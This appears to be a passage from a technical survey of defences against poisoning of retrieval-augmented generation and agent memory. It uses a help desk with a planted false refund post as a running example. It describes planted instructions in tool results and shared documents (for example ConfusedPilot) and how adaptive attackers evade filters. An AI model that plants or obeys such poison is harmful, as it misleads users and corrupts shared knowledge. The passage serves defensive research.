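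*MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) measures what happens to poison after it enters memory. The benchmark has 155 task sequences of 3 to 60 sessions each, covering office work, travel, banking and Slack messaging. The attacker adds one malicious instruction to one tool result, normally in the first session, and does nothing more. The agent then continues with ordinary tasks, reading from memory before each session and writing to it afterwards.

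The benchmark separates surviving poison from copies by comparing the memory before and after the poisoned session. Any entry that contains the poison immediately after that session is an original. If a later session creates another entry containing the poison, or rewrites a clean entry to include it, that entry is a copy. The benchmark can then classify each later session that retrieves poison by whether it retrieved originals, copies or both.

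The table gives results for five memory systems with the GPT-5.6-Luna model, on tasks from a single domain. In each cell, the first figure is for a basic instruction and the second is for an instruction that another model had optimised for that memory system.

| Memory system | What it retrieves | Later sessions that retrieved poison | Share of those that retrieved a copy | Later tasks in which the attack succeeded |
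|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | Linked notes | 90% → 93% | 40% → 63% | 21% → 44% |
| Graphiti | Facts from a graph | 33% → 31% | 18% → 37% | 8% → 9% |
| Letta | Core memory and search results | 65% → 72% | 23% → 54% | 15% → 46% |
| Mem0 | Extracted facts | 57% → 72% | 22% → 46% | 8% → 21% |
| Memora | Facts and linked past sessions | 86% → 93% | 38% → 52% | 20% → 30% |

Graphiti stored the basic poison in 98% of runs but retrieved it in only a third of later sessions, because it returns short facts and often leaves out the original text. Extraction thus removed much of the poison here, but LightRAG's extraction carried excluded text into the prompt, so a firm shouldn't count on extraction as a filter.

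Copies can form when the agent obeys a stored instruction and then records what it did. Later, the agent may retrieve both the instruction and a record that looks like a precedent for following it. Yang and colleagues suggest that this makes the instruction more credible, and attacks did succeed more often when copies were more common. But the agent would also obey a more persuasive instruction more often, creating more copies. Yang and colleagues did not delete the copies and rerun the tasks, so the size of any reinforcing effect is unknown.

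The results also depend on how full the memory is. In a harder test, with tasks from all four domains and about 50 harmless conversations already in the agent's memory, the attack succeeded in at most 5.3% of later tasks, and in none with Letta. With Memora, it still succeeded at least once in 45% of runs.

Copies create two problems for the help desk. With the optimised instructions, 37–63% of the sessions that retrieved poison retrieved at least one copy, so deleting only the original entry would have left poison in memory. Also, if a digest, a help article and an assistant's note all repeat one forum post, a program that compares claims could count them as three agreeing sources. Parent links let the program trace all three to the post, count them as one source and find them all when the firm withdraws the post.

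## Ranking and filtering chunks by their metadata

Once every chunk carries a trust class and a record of its origin, the retriever can use them to decide which chunks reach the model. It can apply a hard rule, which excludes a chunk however well it matches the question, or soft weighting, which keeps the chunk but moves it up or down the ranking according to its trust score.

### Hard rules

| Metadata | Rule | At the help desk |
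|---|---|---|
| Permission | Return only chunks the user may read | Internal pricing notes stay out of answers to customers |
| Tenant (an organisation sharing the system with others) | Return only chunks from the user's own organisation and shared areas | One business customer's files never appear in another's answers |
| Source class | Return only the classes allowed for this kind of question | Refund answers come from policy pages |
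| Validity status | Skip expired and revoked entries | A withdrawn forum post stays out even if nothing else matches |

Each of these rules should exclude a chunk rather than lower its score, because a revoked chunk with a low score would still appear whenever few others matched the question. A chunk with a missing field should also fail the check, or an attacker could benefit from leaving the field blank.

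Arceo and Narsing (2026) point out in *Securing the Agent* that ordinary retrieval ranks documents by relevance and ignores authorisation, so one tenant's question can bring up another's confidential file. The safest place to check permissions is in the database itself. The survey *Protection Is Not One Event* (2026) reports a test in which permission checks inside the database engine cut retrieval across tenants from 0.2% to zero over 1,000 queries.

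*Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control* (Bhatt, Rajore and colleagues, 2025), a position paper from Microsoft, argues that only deterministic access checks can reliably prevent leaks, because filters that scan prompts or outputs sometimes fail. It also argues that the checks should cover everyone who will see the result. If a support agent uses the assistant to draft a reply to a customer's email, the system should retrieve only chunks that both the agent and the customer may read. Otherwise, instructions hidden in the email could make the model put confidential text in the draft.

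### How permissions limit the reach of a poisoned upload

Permissions exist mainly to protect secrets, but they also limit how many people one poisoned upload can mislead. Suppose the firm has 500 business customers with 20 staff each, and every customer can upload files to a private area. A poisoned file there can affect at most 20 people, while the same file in a shared area could affect 10,000. Permissions don't limit the reach of the false refund post in this way, because every customer is allowed to read the forum.

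An insider can spread a false document by sharing it with colleagues. In *ConfusedPilot* (2024), RoyChowdhury, Luo and colleagues tested Microsoft's Copilot for Microsoft 365 in an imaginary company where a saleswoman shared a false sales report with the sales director. At first Copilot cited both her report and the genuine one, so the director could see the conflict. When the false report also contained a statement that it took precedence over other documents, Copilot left out the genuine figures. The saleswoman didn't need access to the director's other files. A firm can reduce this risk by requiring approval before a document becomes readable across the whole company.

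Permission checks don't establish that the text they let through is true or harmless. Mu and colleagues call access control the first line of defence, but note that instructions planted in a document open to everyone can still reach the model. *Kernel-Managed Shared Memory for System-Wide Personalization* (2026) describes a similar limit for agents that share a memory. Its checks kept private memories from other agents in all 450 trials, but a malicious agent with permission to write could still corrupt the shared information. The checks also assume that the system has identified the user correctly.

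The strictest arrangement gives each user a separate store, but this can remove a lot of useful material. Li, Kang and colleagues (2026) tested a medical assistant whose users shared one memory in *SAFE-Mem*. An attacker with an ordinary account planted entries that made the assistant look up the wrong patient. With no defence, 69% of the code it ran for other users' questions targeted the wrong patient. Separate memories cut this to zero, but also removed 71.4% of the memories that harmless questions would have retrieved. Labels recording whose authority each memory carried also cut the rate to zero, and removed only 2.0% of those memories.

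The labels worked by blocking the final action. The assistant still drafted code for the wrong patient on 72.4% of the questions, but a check then stopped the code from running. A help desk that replies in text has no such final step, so these labels can't be relied on to give it the same protection.

Separate stores also take up more space. *RedMem-Store* (2026) found that in the vector database Qdrant, separate collections multiplied storage by 8,327 for a group making up 73% of users. A shared collection multiplied it by less than ten, but queries became slower as the collection grew. A firm with 500 business tenants could probably give each its own store, while a consumer service with millions of users would need filters on a shared index.

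### Allowing a source for some questions only

Using only policy pages to answer refund questions excludes the false forum post, as long as the post is labelled correctly and the system recognises that the question is about refunds. A rule that looks for the word "refund" might miss a customer's question such as "Can I still send this back?"

SAFE-Mem applies a more general version of this rule. It sorts stored claims into five levels, from a description of what someone said to a permission that changes what the agent may do. A claim's source limits its level, so a claim from a web page never counts as more than a description. A model then decides which level the user's request needs, and the system removes claims below that level before ranking the rest. At the help desk, the system could use the forum to answer "What are customers saying about refunds?" but not "How long do I have?"

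On a benchmark of attacks on agent memory, SAFE-Mem cut the attack success rate with GPT-5.6-terra from 26.7% to 2.6%. Louck's origin-based defence, which in this test withheld everything derived from outside content, reached 2.7%. But with Louck's defence the agent could recall only 9.6% of what users had explicitly asked it to remember, compared with 86.3% with SAFE-Mem. Attacks rewritten to target SAFE-Mem's individual parts, tested on three other models, raised its attack success rate by at most 1.4 percentage points.

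The method depends on classifying requests correctly, and the model distinguished requests for a description from all others 94.0% of the time. Li and colleagues also do not claim that the method stops plain falsehoods, because a false statement on a web page is still a valid answer to a question about what the page said.

### Two ways to weight by trust

For chunks that pass the hard rules, a simple method multiplies similarity by a source prior, a fixed number for each type of source:

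score = S × λ

Here S is the chunk's similarity to the question and λ is the prior for its source. *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon, 2026) uses hand-chosen priors for health information: 0.95 for peer-reviewed work, 0.90 for government pages, 0.75 for established news, 0.70 for reports by organisations, 0.50 for blogs, 0.40 for user posts, 0.35 for unknown sources and 0.30 for AI-generated text.

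The alternative is a weighted sum of trust and similarity:

score = α × τ + (1 − α) × S

where τ is the trust score and α, between 0 and 1, sets how much trust counts. Li and Chen (2026), in *Feedback-Assisted Trust Propagation over Document Relation Graphs for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, use this form with α = 0.6, after scaling the similarities to a common range.

Suppose the firm gives policy pages 0.90 and forum posts 0.40, and the false post matches the refund question slightly better than the policy page does:

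| Chunk | Similarity | Trust | Product | Weighted sum (α = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy page, 30 days | 0.78 | 0.90 | 0.702 | 0.852 |
| Forum post, 90 days | 0.86 | 0.40 | 0.344 | 0.584 |
| The same post with a forged official label | 0.86 | 0.90 | 0.774 | 0.884 |

Both formulas rank the post below the policy page when its label is correct, but a forged label moves it to the top. The reliability of the score therefore depends on the accuracy of the provenance record.

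These weights can also let official pages that barely concern the question push out a forum post that answers it. Under the product, any official chunk with a similarity above about 0.38 outranks the forum post, and under the weighted sum, a similarity of 0.12 is enough.

Jia, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) make this objection to weighted sums in *AuthRank*. Their system first takes the 2k chunks most similar to the question, then ranks those by authority alone and keeps the top k. This keeps unrelated documents out when the index holds plenty of relevant ones. But the least similar of the 2k chunks can still outrank the most similar, so it would be sensible to add a minimum similarity score.

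### What source priors achieved in a test

Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon tested their priors in July 2026 on 120 health documents and ten questions. Ten of the documents contained false medical claims and carried low-trust labels. For each question, the system fetched the 15 most similar documents, multiplied each document's similarity score by its prior and kept the top five.

Precision at five, the share of the top five documents that were relevant, rose from 0.48 to 0.72. The share that were planted fell only from 0.32 to 0.28. The planted share fell on four questions, stayed the same on four and doubled on two. Every question still had at least one planted document in its top five.

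On average, the results for each question gained 1.2 relevant documents and lost only 0.2 planted ones, so most of the gain in precision came from removing irrelevant documents. Results got worse on two questions, and the researchers suggest this happened because the priors pushed down other low-rated but harmless documents, making room for planted ones.

These figures come from ten questions with no significance test, and Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon call them exploratory. The false documents also had accurate labels, which made the test easier. In a further comparison, planted documents with forged high-trust labels were harder to suppress. The results give the firm little reason to rely on a prior where it could use a hard rule.

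### Estimating reliability from agreement

A firm that indexes hundreds of outside sources can't rate them all by hand. Hwang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability*, estimate their reliability by comparing their answers:

1. Write a set of factual questions that the documents should be able to answer.
2. Have a model answer each question from each source separately, or reply "I don't know" if the source has nothing relevant.
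3. Hold a vote on each question, with equal weights at first.
4. Score each source by w, the share of its answers that match the winning ones, leaving out the "don't knows".
5. Give the source a new voting weight, v = N × w − 1, where N is the number of sources. Repeat from step 3 until the weights settle.

With five sources, one that matches 80% of the winning answers gets a weight of 3, and one that matches 20% gets zero.

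The researchers tried this on two politicians and a news account on X, using Google News to check their claims. The estimated reliabilities were 0.175, 0.539 and 0.660, compared with 0.165, 0.606 and 0.738 from human fact-checking.

At query time, the system goes down the list of sources and stops once it has found four with relevant information. In a simulation with 1,000 sources, this reduced the number of model calls per question from 1,000 to about nine, while accuracy fell only from 0.780 to 0.768. Accuracy was 0.689 when the system took the four most reliable sources without checking relevance.

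The first vote gives all sources equal weight, so a majority that repeats the same falsehood could earn high scores. Hwang and colleagues acknowledge that the method struggles with specialised topics, where there are few other sources to compare. The refund period is one such topic, since only the firm can say what it is. They also acknowledge that a reliable source could suddenly spread falsehoods if someone hacks its account.

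AuthRank looks for support between documents instead. If a model judges that a later document continues the discussion in an earlier one, the system adds a link, much like a citation. PageRank, the algorithm Google used to rank web pages by their incoming links, turns these links into authority scores. The system then adjusts the scores for a document's age and its author's record. On public test questions with one to five planted documents each, AuthRank improved accuracy by about 10–15% in most cases. The test data had no dates or authors, so the tests could not measure the effect of those adjustments. Jia and colleagues also assumed that the attacker did not know about the scoring.

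### Spreading feedback through related documents

Li and Chen's method, published in September 2026, starts from human feedback on a minority of documents and spreads it to the rest. The system draws a graph in which two documents have a supporting link if they agree or share a source, and a contradicting link if their claims conflict. It then chooses trust scores τ between 0 and 1 that make this total as small as possible:

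Σ w × (τᵢ − τⱼ)² over supporting links + Σ w × (τᵢ + τⱼ − 1)² over contradicting links + λ × Σ (τᵢ − yᵢ)² over documents with feedback

Here w is the confidence in a link, y is close to 1 for a document people have marked reliable and close to 0 for one marked unreliable, and λ sets the weight of this feedback. The first term gives documents that support each other similar scores, and the second makes the scores of contradicting documents add up to 1.

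Feedback is essential because a contradiction alone doesn't show which side is right. The second term has the same value whether the policy page scores 0.9 and the forum post 0.1, or the reverse. If staff mark the post as unreliable with a value of 0.05, the policy page moves to 0.95, and a digest that repeats the post moves to 0.05 even if nobody has reviewed the digest.

The tests used three sets of 300 questions and between 805 and 1,037 documents. Half the questions had planted documents with false answers, and 30% of all documents had feedback. The share of factual documents in the top five rose from 38–57% with ordinary retrieval to 77–96%. The share of correct answers was 3 to 11 percentage points higher than with the best rival method, partly because the prompt also showed the model each document's trust score.

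Some of the improvement came from the way Li and Chen set up the data. Two of the three datasets don't record sources, so the researchers invented source groups and never put factual and false documents in the same group. Feedback on one false document could then lower the scores of a whole group of false documents. A real forum mixes true and false posts. A separate comparison on those two datasets shows how much the groups helped:

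| Method | Factual documents in top five | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary retrieval | 51% | 31% |
| Feedback applied only to the documents that received it | 62% | 36% |
| Feedback spread through agreement and contradiction only | 79% | 44% |
| Feedback also spread through the invented source groups | 92% | 49% |

The third row is the fairest guide for a firm with mixed sources, and it still shows a substantial gain over direct feedback.

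Even with 40% of the feedback labels wrong, the method did better than with no feedback. Coordinated false feedback, such as dozens of fake accounts approving the 90-day post, would be a harder test.

Building the graph took up to 18 minutes because the system compared every pair of documents. At the same speed, comparing every pair of 100,000 chunks would take about four months. AuthRank avoids most of this work by comparing only pairs that are already fairly similar, and a large index would need the same shortcut.

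### Filtering during the search or afterwards

To avoid comparing a question with every chunk, many vector databases link each chunk to its near neighbours and follow the links towards the question. *Benchmarking Filtered Approximate Nearest Neighbor Search Algorithms on Transformer-based Embedding Vectors* (2025) describes three places to apply a filter:

- **Pre-filtering** finds the chunks that pass, then compares the question with those. It works best when few chunks pass.
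- **In-filtering** follows the links but considers only chunks that pass. If few do, the remaining links may not connect, and the search can miss good matches.
- **Post-filtering** searches the whole index, then discards the chunks that fail. It works best when most chunks pass.

Products use these names differently. Microsoft's *Add a filter to a vector query in Azure AI Search*, for example, describes a "preFilter" setting that applies the filter while the search follows the links.

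Post-filtering can leave the model with fewer than k chunks. In an example from Alibaba Cloud's database documentation, a search fetches 40 candidates, but only about four remain because 10% of entries pass the filter. To compensate, pgvector, an extension to the PostgreSQL database, can keep searching automatically until it has enough results or reaches a limit, according to pgEdge's *Iterative Index Scans*. Milvus, another vector database, doubles the number of candidates and searches again, which *Generalized Range Filtering Approximate Nearest Neighbor Search* (2026) describes as inefficient because it repeats searches.

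Xu and colleagues measured how often post-filtering leaves too few chunks when 30% of the index is hidden. If a system fetches α times as many candidates as it needs, it will have too few when more than 1 − 1/α of those candidates are hidden. For example, a system that needs five chunks will have too few if it fetches ten and at least six are hidden, or if it fetches 20 and at least 16 are hidden.

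| Arrangement of hidden entries | Queries that fell short at 2× | Share of the correct top-k returned at 1× |
|---|---|---|
| Spread evenly | 0.7% | 70% |
| Clustered by topic | 8% | 68% |
| Placed near the test questions (worst case) | 26% | 38% |

Fetching four times as many candidates removed the shortfalls in all three arrangements. Xu and colleagues did not measure how much this slowed the search, and a different index might need a larger multiple.

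The clustered result matters most to the help desk, because poison aimed at refund questions lies close to those questions. If staff hide 40 false refund posts, they may still take up most of the candidate list and crowd out the policy page. An attacker could exploit this by flooding the forum with posts that staff are sure to hide. When too few chunks remain after filtering, the software should answer from those or search further, but never fill the gap with chunks it has excluded.

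Filtering inside the search avoided the problem and returned the correct top-k whenever enough visible entries existed, but a newly hidden entry can remain retrievable for a short time. The firm could apply stable rules, such as tenant and source class, inside the search and then recheck validity status on the results. That recheck would usually remove few chunks, so retrieving a few extra candidates should be enough.

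### The cost to correct information from new sources

Suppose a software update breaks the export function, and a customer posts a working fix on the forum before the firm has written anything. The post has a similarity of 0.86 and a prior of 0.40, so it scores 0.344. An outdated official article with a similarity of 0.45 scores 0.405. If the index has five such articles, the fix never reaches the model.

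Jia and colleagues encountered the same problem with reports on security threats. In one test, an attacker's blog claimed that a malicious web domain was safe. AuthRank gave the blog a very low score, and the system correctly replied that it had no reliable information. A genuine first warning from an unknown researcher would also receive a low score, because no earlier documents support it. The researchers acknowledge this drawback but did not measure how often the system suppressed correct new reports.

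A source type that starts with a low prior may also have no chance to raise it. Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon tried updating their priors after each question, using the known correct results as feedback, but their rule changes a type's prior only when a source of that type reaches the top five.

Excluding such sources entirely widens the gap. *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (2026) describes the choice as one between trust and coverage, since a curated collection cannot answer every question. The help desk can choose separately for each topic. It could use only policy pages for refunds but include the forum for troubleshooting, since customers often find faults first. It could also reserve one of the five slots in troubleshooting answers for the best-matching forum post. That guarantees a slot to any attacker who writes the best match,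 so it would be a bad rule for refunds or anything else the firm decides itself.

The firm can measure how often the ranking leaves out correct forum posts by collecting old posts that its engineers later confirmed and asking the questions those posts answer.

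## Filtering retrieved chunks by their content

A forum that the help desk allows for troubleshooting questions can contain a planted answer with accurate metadata. The system has one more chance to catch it after retrieval, before the model receives the prompt. By then, the system has the customer's question and the other chunks retrieved for it, neither of which was available at ingestion.

A filter can use the question to help detect poisoned chunks, because attackers write them to fit it. *Defending Against Knowledge Poisoning Attacks During Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Edemacu, Shashidhar and colleagues, 2025) describes FilterRAG, which has a small model answer the question from each chunk alone. FilterRAG then counts how often words from the question and that answer, or words with similar meanings, occur in the chunk. It divides the total by the number of different words in the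 chunk and removes chunks with high scores. Planted text tends to score high because it has to both match the question and push an answer.

A good help-desk entry also opens with the reader's question and then answers it: "How long do I have to claim a refund? You have 30 days." Most tests of these filters use general collections such as Wikipedia, where passages rarely open this way, so they may understate how many genuine help pages a filter would remove.

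### Looking for odd chunks in a wider search

RAGuard, the filter in *Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation against Poisoning Attacks*, works in five steps:

1. It retrieves three times as many chunks as the model needs, such as 15 instead of five, so that honest chunks are more likely to outnumber planted ones.
2. It cuts each chunk in two and measures the perplexity of each half. An awkward opening joined to a fluent false passage then stands out.
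3. It removes a chunk if either half has unusually high perplexity or the two halves differ unusually. Each limit cuts off the most extreme 2.5% of a random sample of 1,000 chunks from the index.
4. It removes chunks that are suspiciously similar to the question.
5. It passes the best five of the remaining chunks to the model.

Against the PoisonedRAG attack, RAGuard missed 3.8% of the planted texts on Natural Questions and wrongly removed 2.8% of the clean ones. On HotpotQA it missed 5.9% and wrongly removed 9.9%.

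The published limit for the fourth step also comes from the random sample. It would remove nearly every retrieved chunk, because almost any chunk in the top 15 out of 2.7 million is more similar to the question than 97.5% of random chunks. The low false-positive rates suggest that the tests used a different limit. An operator would also need a different one, and could set it from clean chunks that past questions retrieved.

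The paper also gives a lower bound on accuracy, but it is not useful in practice. The proof assumes that poison is no more common among the retrieved chunks than in the whole index, but attackers write poison specifically to be retrieved. Even if this assumption held, the published formula would guarantee at most about 3% correct answers with five chunks.

### Keeping the largest group of chunks

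Bin Munir, Ononto and colleagues (2026), in *TRIS*, retrieve 50 chunks and pass them through up to three layers:

1. A second embedding model re-embeds the chunks, and an algorithm sorts them into three clusters. The filter keeps the largest cluster.
2. The filter compares the question with the first 20 tokens of each chunk and drops near copies.
3. A language model answers the question from memory and then judges each chunk against that answer. The filter drops chunks that clearly contradict it without evidence of a genuine update, and keeps any that the model can't judge.

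The main results are for the first two layers, which add about 12 milliseconds. Against a black-box attacker, who has no access to the retriever, they reduced the ASR from 67% to 3% on Natural Questions, from 87% to 14% on HotpotQA and from 64% to 4% on MS-MARCO. The second layer alone reduced it to 4% on Natural Questions, so most of the reduction on that dataset came from spotting a copied question.

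A white-box attacker, who knows the retriever's parameters, can make a text rank highly without copying the question. The first two layers reduced this attacker's attack success rate on Natural Questions only from about 74% to 53%, and adding the third reduced it to 27.8%. In tests with live retrieval, the third layer added 16–19 seconds per question.

The third layer also depends on the model's training data. On ten questions about events after training, it made no judgements and kept every document. It would probably do the same for a question about a small firm's refund period, leaving only the first two layers to protect the help desk.

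### Removing the tightest group of chunks

*GuardRAG*, published in October 2026, makes nearly the opposite bet. It assumes that several planted texts promoting one answer will resemble each other more than honest texts do. The filter doubles the number of retrieved chunks to ten, removes near-duplicates and groups the rest by similarity. It then scores each group of at least three chunks:

suspicion = relevance to the question × log(size + 1) ÷ average distance from the group's centre

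The filter drops the group with the highest score. With five planted texts per question, the average attack success rate across six models was 0.8% on Natural Questions, 4.0% on HotpotQA and 8.0% on MS-MARCO.

The filter can't act on a group of one or two planted texts, and it may remove legitimate chunks that repeat one another. In a test on a clean collection, adding paraphrases of correct passages lowered accuracy from 90% to 72%. If five help articles paraphrase the 30-day rule, GuardRAG might delete all five and leave the forum post with the 90-day claim. TRIS would be more likely to keep the articles. But if five forum accounts repeat the 90-day claim and only the policy page contradicts them, TRIS might keep the false posts, while GuardRAG would be more likely to remove them.

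TrustRAG, an earlier filter, also looks for tight clusters. To avoid discarding clean chunks, it checks whether the chunks in a cluster share wording, and it compares what remains with the model's own knowledge. Its measured performance varies widely. *Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation against Poisoning Attacks* reports that TrustRAG removed 55% of clean texts during a PoisonedRAG attack on Natural Questions. On the same dataset, the ASR with TrustRAG was 2% in Bin Munir and colleagues' test and 9–18% in Quan and colleagues' tests. The studies used different models and numbers of planted texts, so a filter's score in one paper is a poor benchmark for a different filter tested in another.

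### Taking a vote

*Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduced a method called isolate-then-aggregate. Its system, RobustRAG, has the model answer the question separately from each chunk or small group of chunks, so a planted chunk can corrupt only its own group's answer. The system extracts keywords from the answers and counts how many answers contain each one. The model then writes a reply from the question and the most frequent keywords, without seeing the chunks. A second version combines the model's next-token predictions from each group instead of counting keywords.

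Suppose a refund question retrieves five clean chunks, of which three say 30 days and two don't mention a period. The system keeps any number with at least two votes. In the worst case, each chunk the attacker adds pushes out one of the three that say 30:

| Planted chunks in the top five | Fewest votes for 30 | Most votes for 90 | Number kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 0 | 30 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 30 |
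| 2 | 1 | 2 | 90 |

The system still returns the correct number whatever a single planted chunk contains, but may not if there are two. This is the idea behind certified robustness. A certificate is a proven minimum for the quality of the answer, whatever text the attacker places in a fixed number of slots, so it also covers adaptive attackers.

Xiang and colleagues mostly tested RobustRAG with one malicious chunk among ten. On the RealtimeQA dataset, it answered 71% of questions correctly without an attack and could certify that 38% would still be answered correctly under attack. It may also answer some of the remaining questions correctly under attack, but without a guarantee. Certifying a question requires its correct answer and the clean search results, so an operator can certify test questions but not a live customer's question.

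### When the majority is wrong

RobustRAG becomes much weaker as the share of planted chunks grows. In *ShieldRAG*, Wei, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested it with enough planted texts to fill all five slots. The table compares their results on Natural Questions with those from two other studies that also used the PoisonedRAG attack.

| Study | Planted texts | ASR with RobustRAG |
|---|---|---|
| Quan and colleagues | 1 in 10 | 6–18% |
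| *GuardRAG* | 3 in 10 | 24–30% |
| *GuardRAG* | 5 in 10 | 30–76% |
| Wei and colleagues | Up to 5 in 5 | 73–95% |

Only chunks that answer the question can outvote poisoned ones. Suppose the system retrieves ten chunks about refunds. Two poisoned forum posts give the refund period as 90 days, the policy page gives it as 30, and the other seven don't mention it. The poisoned posts make up a fifth of the chunks but two thirds of the votes. If only the policy page covers the question, even one false post produces a tie. Xiang and colleagues point out that a person with only the same passages could not do better. The help desk can avoid this problem with a source rule for refund questions.

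Adding correct text helps where several good sources exist. *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* added more passages containing the correct answers to its datasets. With no defence, this cut the success rate of the black-box PoisonedRAG attack on Natural Questions from 62% to 11%. An attack designed to work with a single planted text still succeeded 50% of the time, down from 88%. A firm could state an important rule on several official pages, though this would make GuardRAG more likely to remove those pages.

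### RAGSentinel and its certificate

RAGSentinel, which Quan and colleagues released in August 2026, looks for a majority in a model's internal representations instead of its answers. It uses a separate encoder whose internals the operator can inspect:

1. The encoder processes the question alone, then with each chunk. The change in its internal state is that chunk's shift.
2. The filter keeps the dimensions that respond most, limits very large shifts and subtracts the average shift, to remove what all the chunks have in common.
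3. It finds the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the adjusted shifts. Outliers affect this point less than they affect an average.
4. It scores each chunk by how far its direction differs from that of the median and of its nearest neighbours, then passes at most half the chunks, rounded up, to the model.

Suppose k′ of the k retrieved chunks are poisoned. Quan and colleagues prove that the filter returns exactly half the chunks, rounded up, with no poison among them, if all these conditions hold:

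- k′ < k/2.
- r > Δ × k/(k − 2k′), where r is the distance of the honest shifts' average from zero, and Δ is the largest distance between two honest shifts.
- Every poisoned shift differs in direction from every honest shift by more than any two honest shifts differ from each other.
- G > D/(1 + σ), where G is the proven minimum gap between poisoned and honest scores, D is the proven maximum honest score, and σ measures the relative spread of all the scores.

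An honest majority is therefore not enough. The second condition is very hard to meet because subtracting the average makes all the shifts add up to zero. With one poisoned chunk in ten, the average honest shift is only a ninth as long as the poisoned one. The condition then holds only if the poisoned shift is more than 11 times as long as the distance between the two least similar honest shifts, so the honest chunks would have to be almost interchangeable.

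RobustRAG's certificate covers any text the attacker might write, but this one doesn't cover poison that resembles legitimate text. That could easily exclude a copy of the policy page with only the number changed, since such edits barely move an embedding.

RAGSentinel did much better in tests than its certificate guarantees. With one poisoned chunk in ten, the ASR was at most 11% across three datasets, three models and three attacks, compared with 24–65% without a defence. RAGSentinel increased the response time on Natural Questions from 0.49 to 0.99 seconds. Without an attack, accuracy on MS-MARCO stayed at 82% with one model but fell from 86% to 72% with another. False answers outnumbered correct ones once four of the ten chunks were poisoned, even though the other six were clean.

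### Searching again to check an answer

Voting and clustering can only compare the chunks that the first search returned. ShieldRAG, published in November 2026, uses those chunks to suggest answers and then searches for new evidence:

1. It retrieves five chunks and drops those with unusually little or unusually much keyword overlap with the question.
2. The model answers the question separately from each remaining chunk.
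3. The model rewrites the question around each candidate answer. The system searches again with each new question and excludes the chunks that produced the candidates.
4. The model removes irrelevant, conflicting and unsupported claims from the new chunks.
5. The model writes down what it knows from memory and answers from that and the new evidence. It doesn't receive the candidate answers at this stage.

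For the refund question, the second search might look for support for both 30 and 90 days. Wei and colleagues tested ShieldRAG with five planted texts per question, drawn from a mixture of three attacks. With Llama-3.1-8B on Natural Questions, the attack success rate was 5% for ShieldRAG, 13% for TrustRAG and 58% for RobustRAG. ShieldRAG's rate rose to 19% when the second search could return the original chunks.

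That exclusion could hurt the help desk. If only the policy page gives the refund period, and the first search returns that page, the second search can't. The model would then have to rely on its training data, which probably doesn't include the firm's rules. An attacker could also plant extra posts for the second search to find. Even in the published test, the second search returned at least one planted text for 58% of questions.

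The choice of questions also favours ShieldRAG. GPT-4o answered 90% of the Natural Questions set correctly without retrieval, and ShieldRAG with GPT-4o scored 92–93% under attack, so many of those answers could have come from the model's memory. A fairer test for a company help desk would use private or recent facts.

### Results against adaptive attackers

The researchers behind these filters also tested adaptive attackers, but gave them different amounts of help.

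| Filter and dataset | How the attacker adapted | ASR before | ASR after |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRIS, first two layers (Natural Questions) | Paraphrased the question instead of copying it | 3% | 32% |
| TRIS, all layers (Natural Questions) | The same | 9% | 15% |
| GuardRAG (HotpotQA) | Used feedback from the filter to choose less similar texts | 6% | 23% |
| ShieldRAG (HotpotQA) | Rewrote texts to fit the keyword limits, with their scores as feedback | 20% | 27% |
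| RAGSentinel (HotpotQA) | Knew the method but had no access to the encoder | 8% | 11% |

Paraphrasing the planted texts barely reduced their retrieval under TRIS, with an average of 4.97 of the five still reaching the top 50. In a smaller test of 30 questions, which also varied the planted texts in other ways, the ASR was 33% with TRIS and 30% with TrustRAG, a difference of one question.

RAGSentinel was tested against more limited attackers than GuardRAG, so its small increase doesn't show that it is the strongest filter. Its default encoder, BGE-M3, is publicly available, so a real attacker could guess that it is in use and test texts against it. Quan and colleagues leave the study of attackers who have access to the encoder for future work.

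RAGuard was tested against weaker adaptive attacks, which did not use the filter's scores to improve the poisoned texts. On Natural Questions, the share of poisoned texts it missed rose from 3.8% to 4.8% when GPT-4 wrote them, and fell to 1.7% when people rewrote them by hand.

*Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* reports weaker results for filtering. It tested 13 attacks and seven defences, and found that filters designed to detect poison had a negligible effect on most attacks. Defences that combined detection with other changes did best but gave only partial protection. The benchmark dates from May 2025, so it does not cover the newer filters, and it is not fully independent because two of its authors also worked on RAGuard and RAGSentinel.

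### When filtering each query is worth the cost

Query-time filtering runs for every question, while cleaning at ingestion runs only on new chunks. If a firm has 100,000 chunks, answers 1,000 questions a day and checks ten chunks per question, its filter will make as many checks in ten days as a single pass over the whole index would. Query-time checks also make customers wait, whereas ingestion can run in the background.

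Any check that doesn't use the question or the competing chunks therefore belongs at ingestion. The firm could calculate RAGuard's perplexity scores once and store them. Solanki, Praharaj and colleagues (2026) give another example in *Knowledge Base Poisoning Attacks and Defense for Policy-Aware LLM-RAG Framework*. In an index of 60 rules for directing military drones and robots, one planted rule, worded to match every kind of command, reached the model for 17 of 20 test commands.

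Detectors that look for isolated outliers missed this kind of poison because it lay near the centre of the usual commands. Solanki and colleagues' filter caught it by checking whether a rule fitted one of the index's three categories or lay between them. The filter runs at query time and adds seven milliseconds, but the check doesn't depend on the command, so it could run once when a rule arrives.

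Query-time filtering is easiest to justify for systems that search the live web, where the operator can't clean pages in advance. It also suits large archives in which most chunks are never retrieved, and questions that several independent sources can answer. At the help desk, troubleshooting questions fit that last description better than refund questions do. If six customers describe a fix and one gives a different command, comparing their posts may expose the odd one.

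The slower methods make sense where a wrong answer would do serious harm, such as telling a customer to run a command that deletes data. In Wei and colleagues' tests, ShieldRAG averaged nine model calls per question and took about two seconds, compared with 0.4 seconds for ordinary RAG. TRIS can save time by running its third layer only when the first two disagree, which happened for 21% of HotpotQA questions. But an attacker who paraphrases the question can get past the second layer, so Bin Munir and colleagues recommend always running the third layer if such attackers are likely.

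Removing a chunk from one prompt leaves it in the index, so if the filter repeatedly removes the same chunk, the firm should quarantine it until someone has reviewed it. Logging each removal will also help staff trace a wrong answer to its source.

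## Whether models discount text labelled untrustworthy

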